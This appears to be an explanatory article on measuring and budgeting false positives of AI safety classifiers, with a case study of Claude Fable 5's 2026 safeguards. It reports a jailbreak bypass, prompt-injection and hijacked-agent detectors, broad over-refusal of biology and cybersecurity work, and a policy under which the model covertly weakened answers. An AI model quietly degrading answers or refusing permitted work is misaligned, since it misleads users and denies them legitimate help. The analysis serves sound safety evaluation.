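The same thing happens in reverse when a company narrows its rules. For the August biology update, Anthropic rewrote the rules with detailed exemptions for benign uses and retrained the classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Presumably some of that drop came from the rules allowing more requests and some from the classifier telling requests apart better, but we can't tell how much came from each using the total alone.

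#### When developers judge by outcome

Anthropic considers outcomes when it rates jailbreaks. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards to make it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had only reached a borderline behavior that the safeguards block out of caution.

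Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, blocking those requests denies an attacker almost nothing. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. By then, the US government had learned of the report and put export controls on the model, which may explain why Anthropic accepted the additional false positives.

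Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks explicitly uses the outcome test. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, however easily it works. One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero. A label based on outcome can therefore change even when the prompt, the guard and the answer stay the same, so a test set with such labels would slowly go out of date.

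### Measuring the rate

To calculate a false-positive rate, a tester needs prompts known to be harmless. A decent safety classifier flags so few ordinary prompts that the test would need a huge sample to find any errors, so researchers have built sets of harmless prompts that look harmful.

#### XSTest

XSTest's 250 safe questions come in ten groups of 25. Some use words with a second, innocent meaning, and others ask about a video game, a historical event or a fictional character's private details. Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 unsafe questions by changing the safe ones as little as possible, such as by changing the target of "kill" from "a Python process" to "a person". A guard that flags nothing gets a perfect score on the safe questions but misses every unsafe one.

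The set was originally built to test refusals by language models. Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. In a partial refusal, the model might lecture the user about violence and then give good advice on how to kill time at an airport. A guard can only block or allow a prompt, so results for guards and models aren't directly comparable.

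XSTest is also small and no longer very difficult. Each question makes up 0.4% of the set and 4% of its group. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) complain in *OR-Bench* that newer models such as Llama 3 70B handle nearly all of the questions correctly.

#### OR-Bench

OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts, because language models wrote them. Cui and colleagues had a model with few safety restrictions write 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrite each one into five safe prompts that would still sound alarming. They told it to avoid fictional framing, so the set is of little use for judging cases like the novelist's. Three other language models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The researchers built a hard subset from about 1,000 prompts that passed the vote but that several leading models had refused.

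Some of the prompts labeled safe are toxic. Measured against expert labels, the three-model panel passed 16% of toxic prompts and rejected 4% of safe ones. If 100 of every 1,000 rewritten prompts were toxic, the panel would pass 16 of those and 864 safe ones, so 1.8% of the prompts it passed would be mislabeled. Cui and colleagues put the true toxic share below 10%, so 1.8% is a high estimate. But 1.8% of 80,000 is 1,440 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. Models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts than safe ones, so selecting for refusals could concentrate the mislabeled prompts in the hard subset. If a guard blocked those prompts, its correct decisions would count as false positives.

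The labels also mix two of the tests. When the panel judged a prompt toxic, the researchers had another small model answer it, and if the panel found the answer safe, they put the prompt in the safe set. Judging by outcome corrects the panel when it flags a harmless prompt because of a keyword, but it can also put a harmful request in the safe set because the small model answered it badly.

#### Logged conversations and live traffic

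Sets like these show which mistakes a guard makes, but not how often ordinary users will run into them. WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, is closer to everyday use. Testers can also select the part of it most relevant to a given guard. Sharma and colleagues, for example, used a language model to find its harmless chemistry questions. When choosing thresholds, they set separate limits for different kinds of text, and allowed false positives to rise ten times as much on OR-Bench as on multi-turn WildChat conversations.

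Even WildChat only approximates an operator's own traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic set both its separate filters and its exchange classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The filters then flagged almost twice as large a share of production traffic as the exchange classifier, although the two were protecting different main models.

Live traffic has the right mix of prompts but no labels, so reviewers have to read a sample of the flagged queries to find out which flags were wrong. If a guard flags 500 of every million queries and reviewers judge 60% of the sample harmless, there are about 300 wrongful flags per million, a false-positive rate of about 0.03%. Operators have to keep the text long enough for this review. Anthropic cited finding and reducing false positives as one reason when it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its Fable and Mythos models. Even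 with the text, reviewers may be unable to judge a query like the nurse's, because the log contains her question but perhaps nothing about who she is.

### One guard, five rates

In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) present a guard that weighs a harmless reading of each prompt against a harmful one. They trained one version on WildGuardMix, a collection of labeled prompts, and ran it on several test sets.

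| Test set | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| XSTest | 4.00% |
| ToxicChat | 5.34% |
| WildGuardMix (test portion) | 6.08% |
| WildJailbreak | 9.05% |
| AEGIS2.0 | 40.11% |

This guard's false-positive rate on WildJailbreak is more than double its rate on XSTest. The harmless prompts in XSTest are short questions containing alarming words, while those in WildJailbreak imitate the form of a jailbreak. The guard wrongly flags the second kind more often, so neither figure should be read as its general false-positive rate.

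Much of the 40% on AEGIS2.0, by contrast, probably reflects disagreement between two groups of labelers about what is harmful. When Islam and colleagues trained another version of the same guard on AEGIS2.0's own labels, it flagged only 16% of that set's harmless prompts. On WildGuardMix, the AEGIS2.0 version flagged 18% and the WildGuardMix version 6%, so each version did better on the labels it had learned from. The same flag can therefore be a false positive under one group's policy and correct under the other's.

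Small differences on XSTest deserve little attention. Islam and colleagues present their guard's 4.0% false-positive rate as an improvement on the 4.8% of the slower guard it learned from. On 250 questions, that is 10 wrongful flags against 12. With so few errors, the true rate behind the 4.0% could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7% for questions of this kind.

### Prompts, sessions and users

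A low rate of wrongful flags per prompt can still affect many people. If a guard wrongly flags a share *p* of prompts, and flags are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful flag in *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses p = 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's two-stage system flagged production queries, with the illustrative assumption that every flag was wrongful.

| Unit | Prompts | Chance of at least one wrongful flag |
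|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1 | 0.05% |
| A session | 50 | 2.5% |
| A long session with a coding agent | 500 | 22% |
| A month of regular use | 1,000 | 39% |

The unit also matters when comparing systems. At about eight queries per conversation, a rate of 0.05% per query is about 0.4% per conversation, which is not an improvement on the first system's 0.38%.

Flags aren't independent, because a person who gets one is often working on a subject that will produce more. However the flags are distributed, the share of sessions with at least one equals the average number of flags per session divided by the average number in those affected sessions. If 0.05% of prompts are flagged, sessions of 50 prompts average 0.025 flags. If affected sessions have five flags each, only 0.5% of sessions are affected, but those users have one prompt in ten flagged, which makes it hard to get work done.

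The burden can be even more uneven across users. Suppose 1% of users are biologists who have 4% of their prompts flagged, while everyone else has 0.01% flagged. If all users send the same number of prompts, the overall rate is still about 0.05%. Even if each biologist's flags occur independently, 87% of the biologists' 50-prompt sessions would contain at least one flag, compared with 0.5% of everyone else's.

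Companies sometimes publish a figure per session instead. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions in which the safeguards correctly stopped an attack, so it is only an upper bound on the false-positive rate per session. To calculate the actual rate, an outsider would need to know how many of the flagged sessions were harmless. To convert it to a rate per prompt, they would also need to know how long the sessions were.

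An average over all sessions is also a poor guide to any one field. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

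## Setting a false-positive budget

Operators usually start by deciding what rate of wrongful flags they can accept. This limit is the false-positive budget, and they then choose the threshold that catches the most attacks without exceeding it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, writes the problem as

maximize R₁(t) subject to R₀(t) ≤ α,

where t is the threshold, R₁ is recall, R₀ is the false-positive rate and α is the budget. The idea is much older than language models. According to *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research*, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed it with industrial quality control in mind. A factory might, for example, limit the share of good batches its inspectors reject and then try to catch as many bad ones as possible.

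To apply a false-positive budget to a single guard, the operator runs the guard on a large set of harmless prompts and sorts the scores. With 10,000 prompts and a budget of 0.1%, the operator sets the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, so the guard flags exactly ten prompts. The operator then runs the guard on known attacks to measure recall at that threshold.

A tight budget can greatly reduce recall. In the earlier example, where harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, recall is 91% with a budget of 5%, 75% with a budget of 1%, and 46% with a budget of 0.1%. Better training moves the two groups' scores further apart, which raises recall at the same budget. Sharma and colleagues found that training on examples of permitted content improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%, probably because the classifiers got better at recognizing the harmless prompts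 used to set the thresholds.

### The limits Anthropic used

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for their input and output filters in this way, holding the whole system to three limits.

| Harmless prompts | Limit | What the limit measures |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, multi-turn conversations | 0.5 points | Increase over the main model alone |
| WildChat, single-turn prompts | 5% | Total |
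| OR-Bench | 5 points | Increase over the main model alone |

The paper doesn't explain why these limits differ. The loose limit on OR-Bench seems reasonable because its prompts are meant to sound alarming, so even a good guard will flag more of them, and because such prompts are rare in ordinary use. Holding the system to 0.5 points there could have pushed the thresholds so high that many attacks got through. Multi-turn conversations are probably closer to how people use Claude.ai, and a block in the middle of a long one can interrupt a lot of work, so it makes sense that they have the tightest limit.

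The single-turn limit is harder to explain, since those are also real prompts to a chatbot. It may be partly because the limit covers all refusals, including the main model's own. If the main model refused 3% of single-turn prompts without any guard, the filters could add only 2 percentage points. That would still be four times what they could add on multi-turn conversations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a single limit, flagging at most 0.1% of WildChat, and its systems all flagged a smaller share of traffic in production. A service whose traffic is harder to classify than WildChat could instead flag more than the limit.

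An overall limit also allows a guard to be much worse for some users than for others. The classifiers that added 0.38 points on Claude.ai traffic blocked an extra 3.4% of harmless chemistry prompts from WildChat, about nine times as much. When Sharma and colleagues tested them on chemistry exam questions, the false-positive rate was 1.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% on the much harder questions in GPQA.

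*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes the alternative of applying the limit to whichever group has the highest false-positive rate. This would protect chemists, but the threshold would have to rise until the guard flagged very few difficult chemistry questions, and a guard against chemical weapons would then miss more of the attacks it was built to catch. The operator would also need enough test prompts from every group. The paper doesn't claim to control each group's rate, because several of its groups had too few examples.

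The choice of harmless prompts can also make a guard look better than it is. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag about 1% of plainly worded harmless prompts, and the probe caught 79% of the jailbreak prompts that the main models had answered. But plainly worded prompts are easy to recognize as harmless. When the paper compared such monitors with the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate on harmless prompts reworded like the attacks, the monitors generally did no better.

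### A million prompts a day

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its guard catches 95 of those. The table shows what happens at three false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | Wrongful flags per day | Attacks caught | Precision | Wrongful flags per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 500 | 95 | 16% | 5 |
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 95 | 2.4% | 40 |
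| 4% | about 40,000 | 95 | 0.24% | 421 |

In the top row, the guard flags 0.05% of 999,900 harmless prompts, or about 500. It also flags 95 attacks, so attacks make up 16% of the roughly 595 flagged prompts. The rates are realistic because they match the figures for Anthropic's two-stage system, its first system and, on XSTest, the guard that Islam and colleagues built.

In general, if r is recall, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate,

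precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

When attacks are this rare, better recall hardly changes precision. Catching all 100 attacks in the middle row would raise precision only from 2.4% to 2.6%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it. For half of all flags to be correct, the guard could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 10,500.

The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for language models, calculates precision at a base rate of 8%, which is 800 times as high. At 8%, the guard in the middle row would have a precision of 96%.

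*PIDS-Bench* (2026) gives similar calculations for detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the model reads. The better of two detectors has a precision of 89% if 1 input in 10 is an attack, 43% at 1 in 100 and 7% at 1 in 1,000. These figures imply that its recall is about 75 times its false-positive rate, so at the example's rate of 1 in 10,000 its precision would be about 0.7%.

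A detector's precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic it screens. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector that scored respectably on a standard measure of how well it ranks attacks above harmless cases. When attacks made up 2% of cases, it still raised about 12 false alarms for every correct one. Its precision was 12% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 4% when they were all difficult.

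A guard with low precision is not necessarily badly set. Forty wrongful blocks per attack caught would be far too many for a filter that catches insults, but might be acceptable for one that catches requests for nerve agents.

### Choosing the threshold by cost

An operator can instead choose the threshold by comparing costs. Let p be the probability that a prompt is harmful, C the cost of blocking a harmless prompt and L the loss from letting a harmful one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C, and allowing has an expected cost of p·L. Blocking is cheaper when p·L is greater than (1 − p)·C, so the operator should flag a prompt when

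p > C / (C + L).

If a missed attack is 9 times as bad as a wrongful block, the guard should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Nearly all flags near that threshold will be wrong, so a guard can have low precision even when its threshold is set correctly.

Only the ratio of L to C matters. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applies this approach to suspicious documents that a language model might read. It calls the ratio a "governance input", meaning that someone has to choose it as a matter of policy, and tries values from 1 to 20.

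A third option is to send the case for a closer check. If a check always gives the right answer and carries a loss of A, it has the lowest expected loss whenever p lies between A/L and 1 − A/C. If a check is a tenth as bad as a wrongful block (A = C/10) and a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block (L = 1,000C), this range runs from 0.01% to 90%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade of this kind at Google DeepMind. The system uses the result of a probe, which takes little compute, when the probe's score is very high or very low, and passes the cases in between to a language model. In one configuration, the language model handled only 8% of cases, and the combination made fewer errors than either part alone.

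The value of C depends on what a flag does. A warning burdens the user less than a block does, so its threshold can be lower. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) tests this on a clinical AI system, using a model that predicts which answers will be rejected. To withhold answers, the researchers chose a threshold with 88% precision and only three false positives in the test set. For warnings, they chose lower thresholds that caught 94% to 99% of the rejected answers and accepted more false alarms.

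The cost rule assumes that p is a real probability at the service's own base rate, and *Ranking Is Not Deciding* identifies this as the assumption that fails in practice. Suppose developers train a guard on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and it gives a prompt a score of 0.99. In that training mix, the odds that the prompt is harmful are 99 to 1. But if only 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful in live traffic, the true probability is about 1%. An operator who took the score at face value would set the threshold far from where it should be.

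#### Where the two rules agree

A fixed budget and the cost rule can produce the same threshold. Both can be written in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a score is among harmful prompts than among harmless ones. Neyman and Pearson proved that, for a given false-positive rate, no test has higher recall than one with a cutoff on this ratio, a result that *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* explains. The cost rule also sets a cutoff on it, since p exceeds C/(C + L) exactly when the likelihood ratio exceeds

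(C/L) × (1 − b)/b.

Every budget therefore implies a ratio of L to C, even if nobody chose one. The table gives that ratio for the bell-curve guard when 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful.

| Budget | Recall | Implied cost of a miss, in wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 39% | 46 |
| 0.1% | 46% | 85 |
| 0.5% | 66% | 400 |
| 5% | 91% | 6,500 |

An operator who sets a false-positive budget of 0.1% for this guard treats a missed attack as about 85 times as bad as a wrongful block. That ratio might be reasonable for spam but seems far too low for biological weapons.

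The two rules can lead to different thresholds when conditions change. If attacks become ten times as common, a prompt with any given score is more likely to be an attack, so an operator following the cost rule should lower the threshold. An operator with a fixed budget would keep the threshold the same, which protects harmless users from extra blocks but lets through attacks that the cost rule would stop.

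Some developers use weights instead of a limit. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for instance, chose thresholds that minimize a weighted combination of the false-positive rate and the share of attacks missed, with the heaviest weight on false positives in ordinary traffic. Because the weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, a missed attack can still count far more than a wrongful block. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, giving the two rates equal weight makes a missed attack count about 10,000 times as much as a wrongful block. Weighting the false-positive rate ten times as heavily would reduce that to about 1,000.

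Weights can also be fairly arbitrary. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, gives 80% of the total weight to successful attacks and 10% each to delay and to harmful-looking answers to harmless prompts. He describes the weights as hand-picked and not tuned for any product.

#### The cost of a missed attack

The time and work that users lose give a rough estimate of C. L is much harder to estimate for the most serious hazards, because it depends on events that are very rare or have never happened.

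Suppose a wrongful block costs a user $1 worth of time, and a missed request for weapons help has a small chance of leading to a $10 billion disaster. The table applies the cost rule to the same bell-curve guard, again assuming 1 in 10,000 prompts is harmful.

| Chance that a miss leads to disaster | L | Flag if p exceeds | Harmless prompts flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $100 | 1% | 0.12% | 49% |
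| 1 in 1 million | $10,000 | 0.01% | 6.7% | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | 0.0001% | 51% | 99.9% |

The best policy is either to flag about one harmless prompt in 800 or to flag half of them, depending on which chance is right. It would take extraordinary evidence to settle which row is closest to the truth. An error in C matters much less, because raising C from $1 to $10 has the same effect as cutting L by a factor of ten, while the values of L in the table differ by a factor of 10,000. L also depends on how often the main model would have refused the request anyway.

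A fixed budget is practical because the operator can use harmless prompts, which are plentiful, to check that the classifier stays within it, and doesn't have to quantify the harm of a catastrophe. But a budget chosen only because users will tolerate it can imply a value of L that nobody would defend. A sensible compromise is to set a separate budget for each hazard, calculate the ratio it implies and check that the ratio is plausible.

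### Several filters, one budget

Many services run several filters, any one of which can block a prompt, so wrongful blocks add up even when each filter's false-positive rate is low. If five filters each flag 2% of harmless prompts and their mistakes are independent, a harmless prompt passes all five with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. The system therefore blocks about 9.6% of harmless prompts. This figure is the same whether the filters run one after another or in parallel, as they do on Amazon Bedrock.

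Real filters often flag the same harmless prompts, which keeps the combined false-positive rate down. For five filters that each flag 2% of harmless prompts, the combined rate can range from 2%, if they all flag the same prompts, to 10%, if no two flag the same one. An operator can measure its own combined rate by running all the filters on the same set of harmless prompts.

If the five filters make independent mistakes, keeping the total false-positive rate at 2% would limit each filter to about 0.4%. That limit would cut the bell-curve guard's recall from 83% to 64%. Filters aimed at the same attacks can make up for this loss, because one may catch what another misses. If each filter covers a different hazard, adding one means either more wrongful blocks overall or lower recall on the hazards already covered.

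Sharma and colleagues avoided part of this problem by applying their limits to the whole system, so that the input and output filters shared one budget. A cascade avoids it because flags at the first stage don't block anyone and so don't use up the budget.

Users also go without an answer when the main model itself refuses. The main model refused 3.6% of the harmless chemistry prompts from WildChat and the filters blocked another 3.4%, so users would have gone without an answer to about 7% of them. A limit on the increase in refusals covers only the 3.4% added by the filters.

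### How many prompts a test needs

Confirming a very low false-positive rate takes a large test. If a guard flags none of n harmless prompts, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). A guard that flags none of XSTest's 250 safe questions could therefore still have a false-positive rate of up to about 1.2% on similar questions. Showing that a rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 prompts with no flags, and estimating a rate of 0.05% to within a fifth of its value takes about 190,000 prompts.

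Choosing the threshold on the same prompts adds another problem. In the earlier example, the operator set the threshold so that the guard flagged ten of 10,000 harmless prompts, or 0.1%. The ten highest scores vary between samples, and a threshold chosen this way will have a true false-positive rate above 0.1% about 58% of the time.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, set out a correction called the umbrella algorithm, which Tong and colleagues developed. The operator chooses δ, the acceptable chance of exceeding the budget, and sets aside n harmless prompts that played no part in training the guard. The threshold may then flag at most m of them, where m is the largest number for which

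P(X ≤ m) ≤ δ,

and X is the number of flags that a guard with a true rate of exactly α would produce on n prompts. For a budget of 0.1%, 10,000 prompts and a δ of 5%, m is 4, so the operator can use less than half of the apparent budget. With 100,000 prompts, m rises to 83 out of a possible 100. Below about 3,000 prompts, the method can't give any threshold, because even a guard that flags nothing hasn't provided enough evidence.

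The guarantee applies only to traffic that resembles the test prompts. Testing the guard on more old chat logs won't show how it will perform on next month's coding tasks.

Thresholds chosen to minimize cost on a sample are also subject to sampling error, especially when the costs are very unequal. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) studies models that either act automatically or pass a case to a human reviewer. When a wrong action cost 100 times as much as a review, the threshold that minimized cost on the test data depended on a handful of errors. For one model, that threshold led to about 50% higher costs on new data than a threshold calculated directly from the cost ratio.

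### Three cloud platforms at their strictest settings

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in guards of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for protecting AI systems and so benefits if built-in guards look inadequate. The tests finished before March 10, 2025. They used the same main model on every platform, with every safety filter on at its strictest setting.

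The researchers used 1,000 harmless prompts, including code reviews, math problems and factual questions, and 123 jailbreak prompts that had succeeded in earlier tests. The jailbreak prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The table shows what the input filters blocked and what the daily totals would be if the same rates held for the million-prompt service.

| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | Jailbreaks blocked, of 123 | Wrongful blocks per day | Attacks blocked per day, of 100 |
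|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) | 1,000 | 53 |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) | 6,000 | 91 |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (93%) | 131,000 | 93 |

Platform 2 would block about 38 more attacks a day than Platform 1, but it would also make 5,000 more wrongful blocks, or about 130 for each extra attack. Going from Platform 2 to Platform 3 would add 125,000 wrongful blocks and stop fewer than two more attacks. By the cost rule, that would be worthwhile only if a missed attack were about 77,000 times as bad as a wrongful block.

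Even that calculation may overstate Platform 3's benefit, because a difference of two jailbreaks out of 123 could easily be chance. The true rate at which Platform 1 blocks harmless prompts like these could also be from almost zero to 0.6%, and Platform 2's could be from 0.2% to 1.3%. But the gap between those two and Platform 3 is far too large to be chance.

But Platform 3's rate depends on the mix of prompts. Of its 131 wrongful blocks, 95 were math problems and 25 were code reviews, so a service that gets few math questions would probably have a much lower rate. All six of Platform 2's wrongful blocks were code reviews.

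Unit 42 tested each platform at only one setting, so the results show a trade-off across platforms but not within any one of them. Platform 1 missed nearly half the jailbreaks even at its strictest setting, so its customers couldn't have caught more by lowering the threshold. Platform 3's customers could presumably have chosen a looser setting, but the results don't show how much recall they would have lost.

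The report is also inconsistent in places. It gives Platform 3's false-positive rate as 13.1% in one place and 14.0% in another. For Platform 1, it counts 65 jailbreaks blocked and 51 missed, which leaves seven unaccounted for. These discrepancies are too small to change the comparison, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

Unit 42 also ran the test with the input filters off. The main model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, leaving at most 14 for any filter to prevent. Therefore, at least 98 of Platform 2's 112 blocks and at least 100 of Platform 3's 114 were redundant. The output filters caught 9, 13 and 8 of the remaining 14 on Platforms 1, 2 and 3, and each blocked at most two answers to the 1,000 harmless prompts.

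With the input filters on, five of the jailbreaks that Platform 1's filter missed produced harmful answers, while none of those missed by Platform 2 or Platform 3 did. By that measure, the two stricter platforms did equally well in this test, although Platform 3 blocked more than 20 times as many harmless prompts as Platform 2.

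## What a wrongful block costs

The earlier example of the cost rule set C, the cost of a wrongful block, at $1. That may be about right for a student who rewords a question and gets an answer a few seconds later, but it is far too low for a security team that loses an hour while an intruder is inside its network.

### From a lost answer to a lost customer

If a guard blocks a request and the user has no other way to get an answer, the user loses whatever the answer was worth. More often, the user can reword the request or do the work by hand, and loses time instead. Writing for Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that losing time harms security teams most during a live attack.

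A fallback usually costs the user less than a block because the user still gets an answer. Suppose an answer from the best model is worth $10 to a user and an answer from a weaker model is worth $8.50. A block costs that user $10, but a fallback costs only $1.50. If a missed attack costs $1,000, then under the cost rule the operator should block a prompt that has more than about a 1% chance of being harmful, but reroute one at about 0.15%. An operator that uses fallbacks can therefore tolerate flagging many more harmless requests. The lower threshold assumes that rerouting stops the attack, which it won't do if the weaker model can give the attacker the same help.

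A wrongful block can do more damage in automated work, because a program may halt halfway through a job that a person would have found a way to finish. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks and tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. When the monitor for unauthorized behavior pauses a task in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops.

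Wrongful blocks can also make users trust the operator less, even on requests that the guard never flags. A company may hesitate to build a product on a model if it can't predict which jobs will fail. Some users leave for models without filters, and the operator then loses their business and can no longer notice if they misuse a model.

### Small groups with large losses

An average false-positive rate counts every wrongful flag equally, whatever it costs. Suppose a service handles a million harmless prompts, of which 10,000 come from specialists. The guard flags half of the specialists' prompts, at a cost of $20 each, and 0.1% of everyone else's, at $1 each. The overall false-positive rate is only about 0.6%, but the flags cost specialists $100,000 and everyone else $990.

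Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, could hide a similar pattern. If 4% of sessions concerned biology or security and all of them triggered the safeguards, along with 1% of other sessions, the overall rate would still be below 5%.

Tests of Fable 5 by Vals AI, an independent evaluation company, suggest that the losses were this uneven. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures lowered the model's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on graduate-level science questions by almost 38 points. Vals AI also found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

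Specialists may also lose more from each fallback. Anthropic says its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. If that is right, a drug researcher whose requests all go to a weaker model loses a great deal, while a patient asking about a blood test might not notice the difference.

### Claude Fable 5, June to August 2026

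#### A deliberately broad launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and the user got a notice.

The biology classifier was especially broad. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough. It worried about well-funded attackers and about models that could now do real scientific work. In one test, its newest models outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus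 4.8, and said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

The cybersecurity classifiers were also strict. In Anthropic's tests, which didn't include attempts to evade the classifiers, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

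#### A restriction that users couldn't see

The loudest protest was about Claude Fable 5 weakening its answers without telling users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document that Fable 5 would do this for requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in every million.

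Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose help too.

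Anthropic apologized the next day and made the restriction visible. In an explanation reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that users can probe a visible safeguard for its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic had expected very few false positives from it. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

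Accepting more false positives was probably justified, because a hidden error harms the user more than a visible one. A researcher who sees a fallback notice can switch to another tool, but one who gets a deliberately weak answer may build on it or conclude that a good idea doesn't work. Anyone doing AI research also had reason to wonder whether an ordinary bad answer was deliberate, so the policy could damage trust far beyond 0.03% of requests. But visibility doesn't address Howard's objection, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

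#### Suspension and return

On June 12, after Amazon reported a bypass, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new cybersecurity classifier.

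That classifier's extra false positives occur in coding and debugging, which are everyday work for many users. Even a small rise in false positives there could therefore affect more people than a large rise in virology. But the suspension had probably harmed users more, since nobody could use the model for 19 days.

#### The August biology update

The August 7 update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Opus 5.

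Anthropic uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to show why such requests are hard to sort. Scientists developed it after isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help isolating them could come from a drug developer or from someone who wanted a poison.

#### Whether the broad filters were worth it

Anthropic argues that waiting for much better classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. The dates roughly support this. The improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, and users had access to Fable 5 for about 40 of those days. Most of them presumably had few biology questions and gained that time with a better model. A biologist whose requests fell back to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than before the launch, when Opus 4.8 was the best model Anthropic offered the general public.

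This is a good defense if a narrower classifier wasn't ready in June, which outsiders can't check. It does little to justify the restriction on AI development, because critics objected to the restriction itself and not just to its mistakes. As an alternative to delay, Anthropic might have given verified biologists access on the first day, but it promised them a program in the following weeks, with places for only a small number of researchers.

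### What fallbacks did to benchmarks

Fable 5's fallbacks also made it hard for outsiders to measure the model. Anthropic's apps automatically sent flagged questions to Opus 4.8, and the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. The API returned a refusal by default, and testers had to either retry the question on Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure.

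Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers, which covered about 8% of the tasks in its index. Fable 5 came first with a score of 64.9. That score includes answers from two models, so it fairly measures what a user with fallback turned on receives, but not what Fable 5 can do alone.

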